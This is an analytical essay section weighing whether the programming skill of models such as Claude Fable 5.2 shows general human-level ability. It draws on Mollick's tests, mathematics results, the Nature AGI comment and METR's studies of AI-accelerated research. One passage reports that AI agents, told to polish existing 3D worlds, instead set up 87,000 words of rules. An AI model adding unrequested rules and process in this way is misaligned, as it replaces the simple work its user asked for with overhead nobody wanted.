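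Testing only written work removes most of these complications. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on how well AI did over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations. They found that models have been improving steadily across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. A generation of models that is better at programming is therefore likely to be better at letters, summaries and reports too. But the study covered only tasks that a language model could do in writing, so the finding does not extend to the drawings, videos and 3D models on which agents still fail most clients.

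## Claude Fable 5.2 and the arguments that programming ability carries over

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is among the best programmers of any AI model. It has also done well at tasks as different as poetry criticism and robot control. If programming ability comes with general ability, that should be as clear in this model as in any other.

### What Fable 5.2 did outside programming

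Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in black hole physics, including one about the Hawking-Page transition, in which hot radiation gives way to a black hole. (Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards in cybersecurity and biology.)

The robotics results are further from programming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, cites the model's results on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 did better than other leading models using the same harness, and better than most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic also filmed it using robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, and says its skill extends to robotics tasks it was never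 explicitly trained on. These results are good evidence of breadth, but weaker evidence of human-level ability, because the benchmark comparison is with other AI systems and nearly any adult can unscrew a bottle cap.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, had early access to Fable 5.2 and tried it on a wider range of work. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes one test in which he asked the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues.

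Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan by the end of a semester. He stopped the test before launch, so nobody knows whether the business would have made money. The model estimated its own chance of success at 20 to 40%. Mollick thought he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. Three hours a week would be about 40 times the 20 minutes a month he had asked for.

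He also had the model recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering the 35 major works on the reading list and annotated the poems with Auden's published comments. Mollick found no major errors and estimated that the work would have taken people months. In a third test, Fable 5.2 wrote a research paper on entrepreneurship. On a first reading, the paper was better than Mollick would expect from a second-year doctoral student, according to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026).

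### Why Mollick calls it "almost" AGI

In his post, Mollick defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

His definition is stricter than general parity in one respect, since it compares the model with experts rather than with a well-educated adult. But it leaves out the physical world and dealing with other people, and Mollick notes that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. Because the definition requires success at only "most" computer tasks, a system could meet it and still be worse than people at a large minority of them, including all those that depend on one particular ability.

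Mollick finds that simple errors and invented facts are no longer the model's main shortcomings. Its first version of the Auden site was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, the model made a children's game about ringing bells. It also interpreted poems confidently without checking what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but found none of them on its own. Mollick was unsure whether the model lacked taste, had different taste from his, or had received poor instructions.

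Another test went wrong in a similar way. Fable 5.2 led teams of AI agents that built 328 virtual 3D worlds in two days, many of which were poor or repeated the same subjects. Mollick told them to stop making new worlds and polish the existing ones. According to 新智元, the agents responded by setting up an elaborate bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules. They could evidently organise a large project but misjudged how much organisation it needed.

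Mollick's post is an informed user's account, not a controlled comparison. He chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself, and no people did the same work under the same conditions. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstrations convincing but could not afford to repeat them. Mollick had also used the term "jagged AGI" in April 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which were far weaker than Fable 5.2 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The term describes an uneven profile of abilities, not a particular level.

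Benchmark results are uneven too. Mowshowitz highlights a large gain for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects. But Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday tasks, still leads on two tests in which a judge rates the finished work. Mowshowitz also finds Opus 5.5 better at editing his writing.

### Code as a general medium

One argument for the inference is that programming, unlike other specialised skills, can be used for almost anything. Fable 5.2 made a short film for Mollick entirely in code. It also turned a small USB keyboard into a games console, although he knew of no public instructions for this. Someone who could not program would have been stuck without a manual, but the model learned to change the colours of the keys and detect turns of the knob by studying two existing programs for the keyboard. It then wrote six games that worked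 on the first try.

In theory, a general-purpose programming language can express any procedure that a computer can carry out, so a model that could write any program could do anything a computer can do. But being able to write any program requires much more than knowing how to program. For example, a program that prints an excellent legal opinion can be a single line with the opinion in quotation marks, and writing that line takes a great deal of legal skill but hardly any programming.

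Code extends a model's abilities considerably. A model that is bad at long division can write a program to do it. It can also use code to search thousands of documents and to keep records that make up for a poor memory. When Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, they worked for almost two weeks and produced about six billion tokens, far more than a model can read at once. According to Anthropic, they kept a plain-language description of each statement so that they could find and reuse earlier results. This is good evidence that a model without built-in long-term memory can carry out a long project.

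But the records worked well partly because a mathematical statement stays true once someone has proved it. In an office, a client may change her mind or a colleague's advice may turn out to be wrong, so whoever keeps the notes has to notice which ones no longer apply. Code can store and retrieve such notes, but a model still has to decide what belongs in them.

The same is true of perception and taste. To move a robot's arm with code, a model first has to work out from the camera image where the bottle cap is. Code can also display a poem beautifully, but Fable 5.2 did not notice that its first website was boring. Software engineering benchmarks mostly leave out this part of the work, because the task description says what to build and the tests determine whether it is right. A model can therefore get a high score without showing that it has the other abilities it would need to use code for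 such tasks.

### Breadth and the *Nature* comment

A different argument starts from what the models have already done. In a comment invited by *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, concluded that current systems have general intelligence. The four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. "We are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence," they wrote, in a passage quoted by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

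Some proponents argue that people set unfair standards for machines. No single person has every ability, and a physicist who can't speak Mandarin or write a symphony is still considered intelligent. They argue that a machine should likewise need only enough breadth and enough skill in each area, and that the best systems are not limited to one kind of problem. They also say these systems would have satisfied Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test machines by whether they could pass as human in conversation.

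*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters because many people use the second term for a machine that matches humans in every area. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* criticises the comment's reliance on benchmarks, which test specific capabilities under controlled conditions. It argues that success on them does not entail general intelligence.

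Chen and colleagues are right that general parity cannot require every human skill, since no human has them all. But the abilities that people lack are mostly specialised. A surgeon and a programmer may be unable to do each other's jobs, yet both have the basic abilities that nearly all adults share. A machine that doesn't know Mandarin is like most people in that respect, but almost everyone can learn from a week's experience, so a machine that can't do so lacks a basic human ability.

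The comment appeared in February 2026, a month before the leading models failed almost completely at the ARC-AGI-3 games. Part of that failure came from the test's set-up, and models have since mastered the games. But the comment had already offered the models' breadth as sufficient evidence, and that breadth did not indicate that they would do so badly.

Their breadth may well justify the comment's conclusion on a moderate standard of general intelligence, but it does not show general parity with humans. It is also separate from the evidence about programming, since Chen and colleagues could make most of their case for a model that wrote essays, answered science questions and held conversations but programmed badly.

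### Mathematics as a second field

Besides programming, models have had their most impressive successes in mathematics. IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play* recounts how an Anthropic employee used Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture is about functions made of polynomials, such as x² + 3xy, that turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the first.

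Mathematicians had failed for 87 years to find a counterexample, but one is easy to check. A computer can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which means the function has no inverse.

Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem was a different kind of achievement, because Andrew Wiles had already proved it in the 1990s. The agents had to write out the whole argument so that a computer could check every step. The formal proof was 13 million lines long and took 11 days, according to Nature's *Anthropic AI ‘formalizes’ proof of Fermat’s last theorem in just 11 days* (2026). In November, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had formalised the theorem in 30 hours.

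To see how much such results add to a programming score, let G stand for general parity, C for a high programming score and M for success in mathematics. Bayes' rule for the two results together is

odds of G after C and M = odds of G after C × [P(M | C, G) / P(M | C, not G)]

Success in mathematics is weaker evidence of general parity if systems that program well but lack parity often succeed in it too. In an earlier invented example, a high programming score raised the probability of parity from 10% to about 17%. If a system with parity would also succeed in mathematics 95% of the time, a success there raises the probability to 29% when half of the systems that program well without parity would succeed, but only to 19% when 85% of them would.

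There are good reasons to think the true figure is high. Developers can train models in both fields by reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the answers. The overlap is especially large in the Fermat project, which was in effect a very large programming job with an unusually strict test. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language, using software based on Anthropic's coding agent.

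Strength in mathematics does not always come with equal strength in programming, however. In a 2025 forum thread started by tdko, one participant pointed out that Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead of o3 in Olympiad mathematics but behind it on SWE-bench. A model that excels at both has therefore shown more breadth than a model that excels at one, but only across tasks where a computer can check the answer. One would expect the same results from a system that is strong on those tasks and weaker on others.

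As with programming, the 95% in the example is too high, since most well-educated adults could not disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Such a result is evidence of ability far above human level in one field, but it doesn't test whether a model has the ordinary abilities that people share.

Evidence from a field where results are harder to check would be more useful. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new models' system card on an exercise in which biologists and other experts had 16 hours to work on a research problem with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model, such as citing barely relevant papers and overrating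 the novelty of small variations on existing work. So the model that formalised Fermat's proof in 30 hours greatly sped up experts' work in biology but misjudged which ideas were new.

### Automating AI research

The remaining argument is that if AI can do the programming in AI research, it may speed up that research until someone builds a system with general human-level ability.

AI 2027, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes this path in detail. Its first major milestone is the "superhuman coder", an AI that does the programming tasks in AI research much faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineer. The definition includes running experiments but not thinking of them or deciding which to run, abilities that come with the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and makes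 AI progress about five times as fast, which helps AI reach the later milestones within months.

The forecast was for a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the summer of 2025, but the best score at that time was about 75%, according to the thread started by tdko. The best models have since passed 85%, but a benchmark score is still far from meeting the forecast's definition of a superhuman coder.

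The size of the speed-up depends on how much of the research is programming. Suppose programming takes up a fraction *f* of researchers' time, AI makes it *s* times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. Research then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If programming takes half of research time and AI makes it ten times faster, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, research would only be twice as fast. A fivefold speed-up would require programming to have taken at least 80% of the time.

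Thomas Kwa of METR has analysed this kind of bottleneck, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Researchers might get around the limit by working differently, for example by testing many more ideas because each test now takes little effort. One commenter on Kwa's analysis describes this happening in product development, where the team can test more ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

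METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence of what is happening in practice. METR estimates that the pace on well-defined tasks has doubled, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica also reports that the team is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies.

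On the simplest reading, 80% of a doubling means that AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If programming was half the work, then by the formula above, AI could have produced that speedup by making programming ten times faster. Anthropic's division of labour may be different, and faster research does not translate exactly into faster improvement on benchmarks. But the calculation shows that an acceleration of this size does not require AI with good research judgment.

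METR also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's strong performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. In June, METR had reached a narrower conclusion about Mythos 5, that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

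People can keep an advantage over AI agents even in research with a clear score. The Decoder describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people begin to get better results than an AI agent for the same money. METR measured it on a public version of the same training contest. Agents often did better on small budgets but fell behind as budgets grew and further improvements became harder to find. Newer models may do better, but a model's early lead on such a task would be a poor predictor of its performance over months of research.

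AI could speed up research substantially while people still did part of the work, and METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report from February for overlooking this. By November, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing a threshold of this kind.

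These are serious reasons to expect rapid progress, but they treat programming ability as a cause of later parity rather than evidence of present parity. Faster computer chips also speed up AI research, but they aren't evidence of general intelligence. Someone could consistently give Fable 5.2 a 5% chance of having general parity now and its successors a 60% chance of having it within three years. The second estimate depends on what researchers can do with the model's help, so it doesn't change the first.

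Faster research would not necessarily lead to general parity, because it could make models even better at programming and mathematics for some time before it does much for their judgment. Much of METR's evidence of acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers, because progress on them is easiest to measure. An automated researcher can also improve performance most easily on these tasks, since it can try thousands of changes and keep whatever raises the score. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the coming year, but the models' abilities could become more uneven during that year even as all of them improve.
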